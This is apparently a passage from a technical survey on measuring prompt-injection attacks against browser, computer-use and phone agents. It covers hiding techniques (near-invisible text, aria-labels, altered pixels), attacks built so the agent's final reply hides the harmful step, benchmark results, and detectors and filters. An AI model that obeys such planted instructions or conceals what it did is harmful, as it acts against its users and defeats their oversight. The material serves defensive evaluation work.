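If a user only glances at the screen, how long an injection stays there matters as much as how faint it is. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to order a kettle and the injection is on the screen for 20 seconds. A user who looks at five random moments has a chance of 1 − (1 − 20/600)^5, or about 16 per cent, of seeing it, and making the text fainter can only lower that chance.

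Users can also notice an invisible injection from what the agent does next. A user can't see an instruction in a button's aria-label, but she can see the agent open a contact form and type in her address. The attack is harder to catch if these extra actions are brief. In one successful run in *AgentHijack*, the agent opened a terminal, copied a file to the attacker's folder, and then went back to the software installation the user had asked for, so someone who looked a minute later would have seen an ordinary installation.

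When an agent asks the user to approve each action, she may never look at the page. She judges a request such as "Submit this form?", and a hijacked agent may describe the step as part of her task. The colour and size of the injected text then make little difference to whether she notices the attack.

Hiding an attack matters most when a reviewer checks the content, because the reviewer can stop the attack before it reaches any agent. But the reviewer may see the content differently from the user. White text on a white background is invisible on the finished page, but a moderation queue that lists posts as plain text would show it. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether a reviewer would accept MIRAGE's pictures.

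### What the final reply gives away

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition to test attacks on agents that work while the user isn't watching. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asks for her urgent emails, and the injection makes the agent mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

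The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate across the computer-use scenarios was 3.13 per cent.

The secrecy requirement lowered these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its reply passed the secrecy check in about 53 per cent of those. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its reply passed only 24 per cent of the time. Without this check, the measured rate would have been roughly twice as high for Gemini and four times as high for Claude.

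The participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They also assume that users read only the final reply. The attack would be visible in the agent's log, but they consider such logs too long to check in practice.

Attackers can deliberately keep an attack out of the agent's reply. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), which tested tool-using agents in AgentDojo, found that the reply doesn't reveal the attack when the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. *WebTrap* (2026) builds injections that have this effect on browser agents, with the attacker's step placed in the middle of the task. As in the full runs of RedTeamCUA, the completed task gives the user no reason to look further. *Will the User Ever Know?* covers only one exchange, and a user might still discover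 the harm in a later conversation.

### Pixel limits and similarity scores

Studies of altered images usually limit how far each pixel may change. MIRAGE allows 16 steps out of 255 and AgentHijack about 32. The limit is measured from the starting picture, which a visitor to the page never sees. In MIRAGE, it also applies only to the noise added to the dark pixels, not to the image generator's redrawing of the picture. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the result can stand out on a plain, pale background.

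They also report LPIPS and total variation. LPIPS compares the responses that two images produce in a neural network, and a lower score means the images look more alike. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so noise raises it. The table shows both scores, multiplied by 100, beside the results of a test in which people saw each attack next to MIRAGE's and had to choose which looked malicious.

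| Attack | LPIPS | Total variation | Picked as malicious instead of MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction ("naive attack") | Not given | Not given | 54 of 60 |
| Instruction to ignore the context | Not given | Not given | 59 of 60 |
| Pop-up | 9.3 | 4.1 | 52 of 60 |
| EIA, adapted | 20.9 | 3.5 | 58 of 60 |
| WebInject, re-created | 27.5 | 6.6 | 55 of 60 |
| MIRAGE | 6.8 | 3.7 | – |

The scores poorly predict which attacks people noticed. The adapted EIA attack has the lowest total variation of the four that were scored, yet people picked it in 58 of 60 choices. The pop-up's LPIPS score is much closer to MIRAGE's than to WebInject's, but people picked the pop-up almost as often as WebInject. Neither score measures what the words mean, and a short request for a password changes few pixels.

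### The contrast ratio

For text, the usual measure is the contrast ratio from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the W3C's standard for making pages readable to people with disabilities. Each colour has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The formula divides each value by 255 to get *c*, and then, for all but the darkest values, converts it to an amount of light:

*C = ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4*

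The weighted sum of the three results is the colour's luminance:

*L = 0.2126 C_red + 0.7152 C_green + 0.0722 C_blue*

The contrast ratio compares the lighter colour with the darker one:

*ratio = (L_lighter + 0.05) / (L_darker + 0.05)*

White text on the very pale grey with the web colour code #FAFAFA has a contrast ratio of about 1.04 to 1. White has a luminance of 1. All three values of the grey are 250, so *c* is 0.980 and *C* is 0.956. The weights add up to 1, so the grey's luminance is also 0.956, and the ratio is 1.05 / 1.006. Black on white has a ratio of 21 to 1, and the guidelines recommend at least 4.5 to 1 for body text.

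A person would almost certainly see an empty area where letters with a pixel value of 255 sit on a background of 250. The model still receives the difference unless compression or shrinking removes it. In the *Repeat-After-Me* tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed text in almost the colour of the page, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. To check whether the letters are still present, a tester can take the image sent to the model and stretch the range from 250 to 255 until it runs from black to white.

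The contrast ratio doesn't matter for an agent that reads the page's text, because the agent receives the words whatever their colour. Vardanyan mentions white text on a white background among the ways Brave's researchers hid text in their attacks on Comet.

Most people can read mid-grey type (#999999) on white, which has a contrast ratio of 2.85, but Khodayari and colleagues would count it as hidden, along with the text with a ratio of 1.04. People also skip plenty of high-contrast text, and the ratio doesn't measure the text's length, its position or how long it stays on the screen.

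### Thirty people comparing screenshots

A study with people can measure what these formulas miss. Dai and colleagues showed each of 30 participants ten pairs of screenshots and asked which screenshot in each pair appeared malicious. One contained MIRAGE's picture and the other contained one of the five rival attacks. Each participant saw two pairs per rival, so each row of the table above covers 60 choices.

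Participants picked MIRAGE's screenshot in 8 of the 60 choices against the pop-up and 6 of the 60 against the plain instruction. The paper's text gives the total number of times people flagged MIRAGE across all trials as 8, but the counts in its table add up to 22 of 300, about 7 per cent.

This is good evidence that MIRAGE's pictures look less suspicious than the rival attacks do, but weak evidence that they look normal. Both screenshots in a pair contained an attack, so a participant who found both suspicious could choose only the more suspicious one. If the rival showed a blatant command, even a clumsy MIRAGE picture would have looked less suspicious. Pairing each attacked page with its clean original would avoid this problem, because people who couldn't tell them apart would pick the attacked page about half the time.

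Each comparison also rests on only two pairs of screenshots, so one unusual page could have shifted a whole row of results. Some of the rival attacks differ from their original versions. The adapted EIA, for example, puts visible text on the page instead of a transparent form field.

The participants were looking for an attack in still images. A user who glances at a moving window while doing something else will probably miss more, including some of the pop-ups that the participants easily spotted. But the participants didn't see the agent click the wrong button, and seeing that might alert a real user.

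### Whether a supervising user would stop the agent

*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared people with agents on the same attacked pages. The researchers altered each of 39 tasks from real websites, such as booking a flight, in six ways. In one, a pop-up privacy policy appears before the user can finish, and its long text contains commands to hand over data that the task doesn't need. Each of 39 people did six tasks using an invented person's details, after being prompted to avoid privacy violations.

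Of the 39 participants, 38 accepted the policy. The attack's success rate was 89.74 per cent for people, 74.36 per cent for an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 17.95 per cent for Operator. The criteria for success differed. A person had to accept the policy and then enter the sensitive details, while an agent had to carry out the planted command. For another attack, which switches on a paid subscription by default, the paper gives conflicting figures for the share of people who left the subscription on, with 76.92 per cent in its table and 35.90 per cent in its text.

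Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not reliably prevent such attacks. The result supports this indirectly, because a supervisor who doesn't read the policy can't object to it. But the participants filled in the forms themselves and had to finish them to complete the study. Someone supervising an agent might become suspicious when it types a health insurance number into a flight booking, or might pay less attention because the agent is doing the work.

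*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer to real supervision. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on eight others. The pages contained dark patterns (designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make) rather than prompt injections, so the study doesn't test whether people notice an agent following an attacker's instructions.

There is little direct evidence on whether a person would notice the attack. VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA rest on assumptions about how the user behaves, and MIRAGE's participants never saw an agent. A direct test would have people supervise an agent through ordinary tasks, a few of them with injections, without telling them the study is about attacks. It would record how often they stop a hijacked run, and whether they do so before or after the harm. It would also need runs without injections, since a user who rejects every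 request would catch every attack but get no work done.

### Text the agent never receives and text nobody sees

An attack can be invisible to people and still be harmless. Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87 per cent of the injections they found on the web as not visible to users, but most of those were in HTTP headers, which most browser agents don't receive either. Anybody could spot VPI-Bench's pop-ups, but they can still be a threat because nobody is there to see them.

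Both mistakes come from leaving a factor out of the calculation. Let *v* be the share of otherwise successful attacks that a person stops in time. With *d* and *s* as before, the rate of completed attacks is

*d × s × (1 − v)*

The table applies this to two invented attacks on an agent that works from screenshots.

| | White text on #FAFAFA | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|
| Legible text reaches the model (*d*) | 20% | 100% |
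| Attack succeeds if it does (*s*) | 40% | 40% |
| **Completed attacks with nobody watching** | **8%** | **40%** |
| Supervising user stops (*v*) | 25% | 90% |
| **Completed attacks with a supervising user** | **6%** | **4%** |

The supervising user stops a quarter of the attacks with invisible text because she sees what the agent does, even though she can't see the text that caused it. The pop-up is five times as dangerous as the hidden text when nobody is watching, but slightly less dangerous than the hidden text when a user supervises. A tester who hasn't measured *v* can still report the rate for an unattended run, provided the report says that nobody was watching.

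## Comparing agents that see the page in different ways

Suppose a tester plants the same instruction on the kettle page and tries two agents. The agent that reads the accessibility tree sends off the user's address in 30 per cent of runs, and the agent that works from screenshots does so in 10 per cent. The agents differ in both their model and their observation channel, and either could have produced the gap. The tester therefore can't conclude that the second agent's model resists injections better, because the observation channel is a confound, a second difference that could explain the result. Comparisons between products usually have this problem, because each vendor combines its own model with its own software.

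### How a channel changes the attack rate

The channel can affect all four factors in the attack success formula (reach, perceive, follow and complete). For example, a screenshot agent that buys the kettle before scrolling down to the planted review has a lower attack success rate, although it hasn't resisted the attack.

An attack can also fail because the model reads the planted instruction badly. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) planted false answers in videos and counted how often models gave them when asked about the videos. When they planted the false answer as speech in the soundtrack, the rate for Qwen3-Omni-30B rose from 14.4 to 61.4 per cent on the multiple-choice benchmark WorldSense. For PandaGPT, it rose only from 25.3 to 25.8 per cent. They attribute PandaGPT's apparent resistance to poor speech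 recognition. An agent whose model can't read small type would likewise look safe in a screenshot test that plants instructions in small type.

Models that read every channel well can still follow different ones, perhaps because their developers trained them differently. Chen and Ghadiyaram also planted the false answer in the text of the question and as words on the screen. The table gives the percentage of WorldSense questions to which each model gave the planted answer.

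| Model | Planted in the question | Planted on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.6 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview | 36.6 | 49.8 |

Flash-Lite looks safer than Pro when the false answer is in the question, but less safe when the answer is on the screen. Which of two models looks safer can therefore depend on where the false answer appears. The figures don't predict attack rates for agents, because these models weren't operating a browser and text inside a question is closer to a user's own words than a web page is.

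An agent that receives both the page's text and a screenshot usually sees a visible instruction twice. The repetition could make the instruction more persuasive or help the model recognise it as an attack.

Finally, an agent's input channel and the software around it affect whether the agent can finish an attack. Cao and colleagues also tried VPI-Bench on UI-TARS, a small model built to work from screenshots. UI-TARS attempted 79 per cent of the attacks on Amazon and 70 per cent of those on Messenger, but completed none. The same step limit, such as the ten steps that Liao and colleagues allowed, can also restrict some agents more than others. The specialised computer-use agents perform one click or keystroke per step, whereas a general model in the same test can combine several actions in one step. Operator also uses steps to ask for confirmation.

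### Adding the accessibility tree to screenshots

The agents in *RedTeamCUA* normally received only screenshots, but Liao and colleagues also tested them with the accessibility tree added. The table gives the results as percentages of cases, counting a case as a success if any of its three runs succeeded.

| Agent | Attack success, screenshot | Attack success, screenshot and tree | User's task done, screenshot | User's task done, screenshot and tree |
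|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.2 | 54.2 | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4 | 33.0 | 96.8 | 96.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3 | 33.5 | 98.2 | 95.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer-use version | 31.2 | 16.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 42.9 | 38.7 | 96.2 | 84.4 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 30.9 | 20.7 | – | – |
| Operator | 7.6 | 8.5 | 76.8 | 60.6 |

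Attack success fell for every agent except Operator with its checks on, where the small rise could easily be chance. Liao and colleagues suggest that models recognise an injection more easily when they have its words as text. Attempt rates fell in all seven rows, which fits this explanation. GPT-4o, for example, attempted 92.5 per cent of the attacks with screenshots alone and 79.2 per cent with the tree added.

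But the agents also completed fewer of the user's tasks, and Operator's completion rate fell by 16 points. The tree may have made some agents less capable instead of more careful. Dividing attack success by the attempt rate roughly estimates the share of attempted attacks that an agent completed. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this share fell from 42 to 28 per cent, so part of the drop in attack success came from failing more of the attacks it attempted. For the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share rose from 67 to 72 per cent, so the drop in attack success came entirely from fewer attempts.

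The two conditions also seem to cover different cases. The screenshot figures are averages over all 864 cases in the benchmark, while each figure with the tree matches a whole number of cases out of a total between 212 and 216. GPT-4o's 54.2 per cent, for instance, is 117 out of 216. This suggests that Liao and colleagues ran only a quarter of the cases with the tree, perhaps those using one of the benchmark's four combinations of wording for the user's request and the injection.

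Wording has a large effect in this benchmark. With screenshots alone, attack success on the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from about 36 to about 53 per cent depending on the combination, so its fall from 42.9 to 38.7 per cent with the tree could be due to wording. The drops for GPT-4o and the computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more convincing. GPT-4o's lowest rate for any combination with screenshots alone was about 64 per cent, well above its 54.2 per cent with the tree. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the lowest was about 25 per cent, compared with 16.4 per cent with the tree.

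### Adding screenshots to the accessibility tree

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests agents that normally read the accessibility tree. An ablation, which changes one part of a set-up to measure its effect, gave them a screenshot as well. The benchmark counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked a planted button or link that led to the attacker's site.

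The small change from 9 successes in 104 runs to 11 in 105 is a difference of 1.8 percentage points. The uncertainty in a difference between two rates *p₁* and *p₂*, measured on *n₁* and *n₂* runs, is roughly

*SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )*

This is the standard error, and here it comes to about 4.1 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured difference:

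*1.8 ± 1.96 × 4.1, or roughly −6 to +10 points*

The test therefore can't rule out that a screenshot more than doubles the attack rate, from 8.7 to almost 19 per cent, or cuts it by two-thirds, to about 3 per cent.

The result is also limited because it covers only three user tasks on one copied site, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely completed them in either condition. The rate of 8.7 per cent is already so low that a second channel could not reduce it much.

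TRAP states in its main text that all the channels, alone and in combination, gave very similar results. Its appendix supports this with figures for only one pair, so the evidence for the general claim is thin.

*RedTeamCUA* tested the effect of adding text to a screenshot agent, while TRAP tested the effect of adding a picture to a text agent, so their results do not directly contradict each other. If text helps a model spot an injection, adding it would lower the attack rate, and adding a picture to an agent that already has the text might change very little. Neither study tested this explanation by running all three conditions (screenshot, tree and both) on the same cases.

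### The same instruction in one channel or two

In *MobileInject*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) always gave their phone agents both a screenshot and a text description of the interface, and moved the injected instruction between the two. The benchmark pairs each of nine ordinary tasks, such as sending a message or adding a contact, with each of 12 attacker goals, giving 108 cases on an emulated Android phone. A program checks the phone's state to decide whether the attacker's goal was met.

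In the version with both channels, the two copies of the instruction were identical. An agent that receives an instruction twice might obey it more often simply because of the repetition. The researchers therefore added conditions in which the instruction appeared twice in the same channel. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Where the instruction appears | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Screenshot, once | 27.8% |
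| Screenshot, twice | 27.8% |
| Text, once | 68.8% |
| Text, twice | 72.9% |
| Once in each | 85.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the text and image channels reinforce each other by more than repetition would explain. They suggest that the picture ties the instruction to what is on the screen, while the text makes it easy to act on. The gap between the channels is strong evidence that this agent follows text much more readily than words in a picture.

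The evidence for reinforcement is weaker. The figures are averages over four of the nine jobs, which would mean 48 cases in each condition. If so, there were 41 successes with one copy in each channel and 35 with two copies in the text, a difference of 12.5 points with an interval of about −4 to +29. The 27.8 per cent for the screenshot doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 48, so those conditions may cover a different set of cases.

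Wang and colleagues also compared individual cases. In 30 of the 108, the attack failed with the instruction in either channel alone but succeeded with it in both. Some of these could be chance, because agents give different results on repeated runs, and a third try will sometimes succeed after two failures. The comparison doesn't include the number of cases where the attack succeeded with the instruction in one channel but failed with it in both, which would show how much of the 30 is chance.

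On a real phone, an ordinary text message normally appears in both channels. Single-channel conditions correspond to special cases, such as hidden accessibility text or words inside a photo. For an agent that receives both channels, an image-only test may therefore understate what the same attacker could do with a plain message.

In *RedTeamCUA*, the attack rate fell when the tree added a second copy of the instruction, even though two copies may be more persuasive than one. The tree also gave the agent the names and roles of everything else on the screen, which might have helped it see that the instruction was out of place. The agents in *MobileInject* had that context in every condition. Both findings can therefore be true, although the models and tasks also differed.

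### One model in two frameworks

VPI-Bench seems to offer a cleaner comparison, because Cao and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both Anthropic's computer-use software, which works from screenshots, and the Browser Use framework, which also lists page elements. The table gives the attempt rate, then the attack success rate, as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Platform | Computer use | Browser Use | Cases (computer use, Browser Use) |
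|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 47.8 / 31.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60, 19 |
| Booking.com | 59.4 / 36.7 | 100.0 / 98.3 | 60, 19 |
| BBC News | 19.4 / 16.7 | 100.0 / 96.5 | 60, 19 |
| Messenger | 59.0 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 13, 10 |
| Email | 38.5 / 37.2 | 41.7 / 36.7 | 26, 20 |

The same model was about three times as vulnerable in Browser Use as in the computer-use software on Amazon's shopping pages, but the reverse was true in Messenger chats, where it was almost three times as vulnerable in the computer-use software. Which framework looks safer therefore depends on the site used for testing.

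The attackers' goals differed, but this can explain only part of the gap. On Amazon, the attacker in 18 of the 60 computer-use cases tried to make the agent follow unauthorised instructions or run a file on the local machine. The 19 Browser Use cases all involved filling in a form with data from Google Drive, sometimes followed by editing or deleting a file. Attacks succeeded in 19 of the 60 computer-use cases (31.7 per cent). Even if all 19 successes were among the other 42 cases, the success rate on those would be 45 per cent, still far below 100.

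Cao and colleagues credit the lower computer-use rates on the shopping, travel and news pages to Anthropic's training against injections and an extra layer in its software. The model was the same in both frameworks, so its training doesn't explain the gap. The extra layer could explain it, but then it should also have helped on Messenger.

The way the researchers built the pages offers another explanation. The Amazon, Booking.com and BBC pages are mostly pictures, so the attacker's request would dominate the text that Browser Use gives to the model. The Messenger and email pages are working copies with menus, messages and text boxes. All six models run in Browser Use attempted at least 94.7 per cent of the attacks on the three picture-based sites, but between 23.3 and 86.7 per cent on the other two. This fits the explanation, but nobody has tested it by rebuilding the shop page with real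 text. Pop-ups that block a page may also be harder to ignore than a message.

The Messenger result comes from only 13 computer-use cases and 10 Browser Use cases. Repeated runs of the same case tend to agree, so if we count each case once, the interval for the difference of about 30 points runs from roughly −6 to +65. The reversal could be due to chance, but the Amazon gap is far too large for chance to explain.

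*MobileInject* gives better evidence that the framework matters, because it ran the same nine models on the same 108 cases in two frameworks, MobAgent and M3A. Average attack success was almost identical, at 51.1 and 50.3 per cent. Individual models moved a long way in both directions:

| Model | MobAgent | M3A |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.7% | 65.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 66.7% | 14.8% |
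| GLM-4.5V | 83.3% | 85.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of the nine models in MobAgent but the fourth lowest in M3A. Rates vary much less than this between runs, at least for GLM-4.5V, whose rate stayed between 80.6 and 83.3 per cent in three repeats.

GLM-4.6V's low rate in M3A reflects the agent's limited ability to carry out the attacker's instruction rather than safety. It completed none of the user's tasks in that framework, but an automated evaluator judged that its written reasoning adopted the attacker's goal in 77.8 per cent of cases. Both frameworks give the model a screenshot and interface text, so the difference between their results comes from something else, such as the prompts or the way the model specifies its actions. Matching the input channels therefore removes only one confound if the rest of the software differs.

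### A test that separates the causes

To measure the effect of the input channel, a tester needs to run one model in one framework that can switch channels on and off, while keeping the user tasks, attacker goals, step limit and wording the same.

The carrier also has to be the same for every agent. TRAP tested 35 injections on the same email page, once with a button and once with a link. The button version succeeded in 66 per cent of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the link version in 9 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 46 and 6 per cent. If one agent were tested with buttons and another with links, that difference would outweigh any plausible effect of the channel.

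A single review on the kettle page can serve as the carrier in every condition. Left alone, the text appears in both channels, while zero opacity restricts it to the tree and `aria-hidden` to the screenshot. The tester can then make five comparisons:

| Effect to measure | One condition | The other condition | Studies with a similar comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a screenshot | Agent gets the tree, with the instruction in it | Agent gets both channels, with the instruction in both | TRAP |
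| Adding the tree | Agent gets the screenshot, with the instruction in it | Agent gets both channels, with the instruction in both | Liao and colleagues |
| A clean screenshot beside hidden text | Agent gets the tree, with the instruction in it | Agent gets both channels, with the instruction only in the tree | Deivasigamani and colleagues |
| A clean tree beside words in the picture | Agent gets the screenshot, with the instruction in it | Agent gets both channels, with the instruction only in the screenshot | – |
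| Agreement between channels | Agent gets both channels, with the instruction twice in one | Agent gets both channels, with the instruction once in each | *MobileInject* |

Before the attack runs, the tester uses harmless codes to confirm that the software delivers the text to the intended channels and no others. Starting each run at the review keeps *reach* the same across agents. Some runs should also start from the beginning, because an agent with the tree may find the page more often, which would raise the user's risk.

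The tester should also test each set of channels on clean pages, so that a loss of benign utility is not mistaken for resistance. For the same reason, the tester should report the attempt rate alongside the attack success rate, and set a step limit high enough for the slowest agent to finish both the task and the attack.

### How many runs are enough

A tester who expects an attack rate of about 10 per cent may want to notice if a different channel raises it to 20. For two rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of runs needed in each condition is approximately

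*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.10 and 0.20:

*n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196*

A tester needs about 200 runs per condition to reliably detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. TRAP's ablation had roughly 105 runs per condition, which gives only about a one-in-two chance of detecting that rise. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10 to 15 per cent, takes about 680 runs per condition.

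These figures assume independent runs, so 200 different combinations of task and injection are better than 200 repeats of one kettle task. Running the same combinations in both conditions also lets the tester compare them case by case, using the cases whose result differs between conditions. Suppose the attack succeeds in both conditions for 12 of the 200 cases, only without the tree for 28, and only with the tree for 8. The success rates are 20 per cent without the tree and 10 per cent with it, but the useful comparison is 28 against 8. Because the conditions agree this often, about 140 cases would give the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

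Some results also change by chance. In TRAP, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed an injection in a calendar entry in one run and dismissed the same link as a distraction in another. The tester therefore has to repeat some cases under the same condition. If 15 of 200 cases change their result on repetition and 36 change between channels, chance may account for many of the 36.

Making every comparison in the table takes seven attack conditions and three clean ones, or about 2,000 runs at 200 per condition. A tester who can't do that many should drop some comparisons rather than cut every condition to 50 runs, which would make the confidence intervals too wide to answer any of the questions.

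Comparing two models takes more runs. Two hundred runs of each model may be enough to show whether one is safer on a given channel. Testing whether the channel affects one model more than the other requires running both models with both sets of channels and comparing the two differences. If the channel leaves the first model's attack success rate at 10 per cent and raises the second's from 10 to 20 per cent, detecting that difference takes about 340 runs in each of the four conditions, or nearly 1,400 in all.

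## Testing defences that inspect text, screenshots or actions

A defence can miss an attack, or it can stop the agent on a harmless page. Testers therefore report two figures for a detector, a program that judges whether an input contains an injection. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both depend on what the detector inspects, because it can't flag text it never receives.

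| What the defence inspects | Example | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Page text or HTML | Filters that delete hidden elements, text classifiers | Words in pictures, altered pixels, text that a custom font draws differently |
| Screenshot | SnapGuard | Transparent text, aria-labels, link addresses, text further down the page |
| HTML and screenshot | WARD | The page behind a link, until the agent opens it |
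| The model's internal state | Classifiers trained on activations | In principle, no carrier that reaches the model |
| The proposed action | DeAction | The harm behind an ordinary-looking click |
| Nothing | A warning in the prompt | Everything, since the model has to spot the attack itself |

### Removing text before the model reads it

One defence deletes page content that a person couldn't see. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026), a design for a browser defence, compares each element in the DOM with the style the browser has computed for it. Its prototype checks for low opacity and tiny type but does not calculate colour contrast. This is a large gap, because low contrast was the most common hiding technique that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. In 851 cases, the injection was in an element no more than one pixel wide or high, and the study also checked for text that was clipped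 or covered by another element. A filter needs a rule for each of these techniques. The contrast rule is the hardest to set, because the usual minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 also catches readable grey type.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tests a broader clean-up for systems that fetch web pages to answer questions. The clean-up strips off-screen text, alt text and accessibility labels, and normalises invisible and look-alike characters. Models followed fewer planted instructions after the cleaning, but according to the paper, the system may also find less of the relevant text. An agent that works from the accessibility tree would lose more, because a button that shows only an icon often has no name except its aria-label.

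Even a perfect filter of this kind leaves every visible injection in place, including forum comments and most pop-ups. Nikolić and colleagues instead filter content by who wrote it. Their software uses the structure of the DOM to find the parts of a page that outsiders control, and replaces each with a placeholder such as "user comment" or "advertisement". The model never receives the attacker's words, so better wording can't help the attacker. The defence depends on identifying those parts correctly, which is difficult on a page the attacker owns, and a placeholder alone doesn't help a user who wants a summary of product reviews.

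### Detectors for text and pictures

*WAInjectBench* tested detectors on material from six published attacks: 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless passages of text, and 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. None of the detectors that needed training had been trained on attacks on web agents.

Of the text detectors, PromptArmor uses GPT-4o to check whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. Known-answer detection prompts a model to repeat a secret code and ignore the passage, then flags the passage if the code is missing from the reply. PromptGuard is a model trained to classify passages directly. Among the image detectors, GPT-4o with a suitable prompt did best overall.

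The table gives the highest detection rate that any single detector reached on each attack, in per cent.

| Attack | Best text detector | Best image detector |
|---|---|---|
| EIA form fields with an explicit instruction | 100.0 | 77.6 |
| EIA form fields without one | 0.0 | Not tested, as the screenshot doesn't change |
| Forum comments and issues from WASP | 60.7 | 92.9 |
| VPI-Bench pop-ups | 95.6 | 93.8 (includes emails and messages) |
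| Pop-ups in the style of the 2024 study | 0.9 | 75.5 |
| Altered product pictures | 40.4 if the caption contains an instruction, 8.3 if not | 13.1 |
| Altered pixels across a page (WebInject) | Not tested | 6.0 |

Text detectors mostly recognise commands, so they miss a false label or caption that misleads without giving an order. They also missed nearly all of the 2024-style pop-ups, even though these contain commands. *WAInjectBench* attributes this to the other text around the command. Image detectors did better on pop-ups, which change the look of a page, but did poorly on small pixel changes.

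PromptArmor's detection rate also fell, from 70.2 to 35.7 per cent, when the researchers rewrote the WASP texts by hand to keep the aim but drop the explicit instruction. The main results give 60.7 per cent for the same detector and attack, a difference the study does not explain. A text classifier trained on half of the WASP material caught 90 per cent of the remaining half but none of the other attacks.

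*SnapGuard* was built for agents that receive only screenshots. It checks whether the image is unusually smooth and reads the text for phrases that ask for clicks, passwords or a change of task. It then inverts the nearly white areas and reads the text again, because this turns pale grey letters on a white page into pale letters on black. On the *WAInjectBench* images, it caught 66 per cent of attacks on average, against 55 per cent for GPT-4o, and took 1.81 seconds per image, against 14.5. However, it wrongly flagged 14 per cent of harmless screenshots, whereas GPT-4o flagged almost none.

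*WARD* (2026) is a guard model that reads both the HTML and the screenshot. Its developers trained it on about 177,000 samples from 719 web addresses, and then against an attacker program that kept adjusting its injections. They report nearly perfect detection on benchmarks outside the training data, with few false alarms. An independent test, described later in this section, produced different results.

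### High scores for the wrong reason

A classifier can also work on the model's activations, as Ye and colleagues' did to measure which source a model attributed a text to. In principle, such a probe covers every channel at once. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, as it replayed 80 recorded web tasks. They planted an injection in one step of each task, as a visible banner, text in the accessibility tree or text in a tool's output.

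The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe for banners reached 0.998. They then redrew each banner with different content in the same place, font and colour, and scored the new banners with the same probe.

| Banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
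|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled letters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured box without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe detected added text on the screenshot but did not distinguish attacks from gibberish. The 0.718 result may reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but it rests on only five harmless texts. With 20 tasks in the test set, the 0.489 result has an interval from 0.327 to 0.647, so a moderate difference is also possible.

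The probes for planted text scored 0.705 in the accessibility tree and 0.771 in tool output. A much simpler classifier scored 1.000 on both. It used four numbers about each step, including how much longer the model's input was than in the clean version of the same step. Planted text always makes the input longer, so a classifier could get a perfect score on this test without using the content of the planted text. The simple classifier wouldn't work as a defence, because in real use there is no clean version to compare with.

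Li and colleagues studied one small model on recorded tasks and marked a step as attacked if it contained an injection, whether or not the model would have obeyed it. A probe could still be useful, but their result means that a high score needs a control with scrambled text before anyone treats it as evidence of detection.

Models that judge screenshots need a similar check. The words "Add gift wrap" on the kettle page would divert the agent if the user wants only a kettle, but not if the user asked for a wrapped present. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, built 9,954 pairs of user requests and screenshots on this principle. They drew the planted text onto real pages and recorded its exact location, then asked six models whether any text on the page diverted the agent and, if so, where it was.

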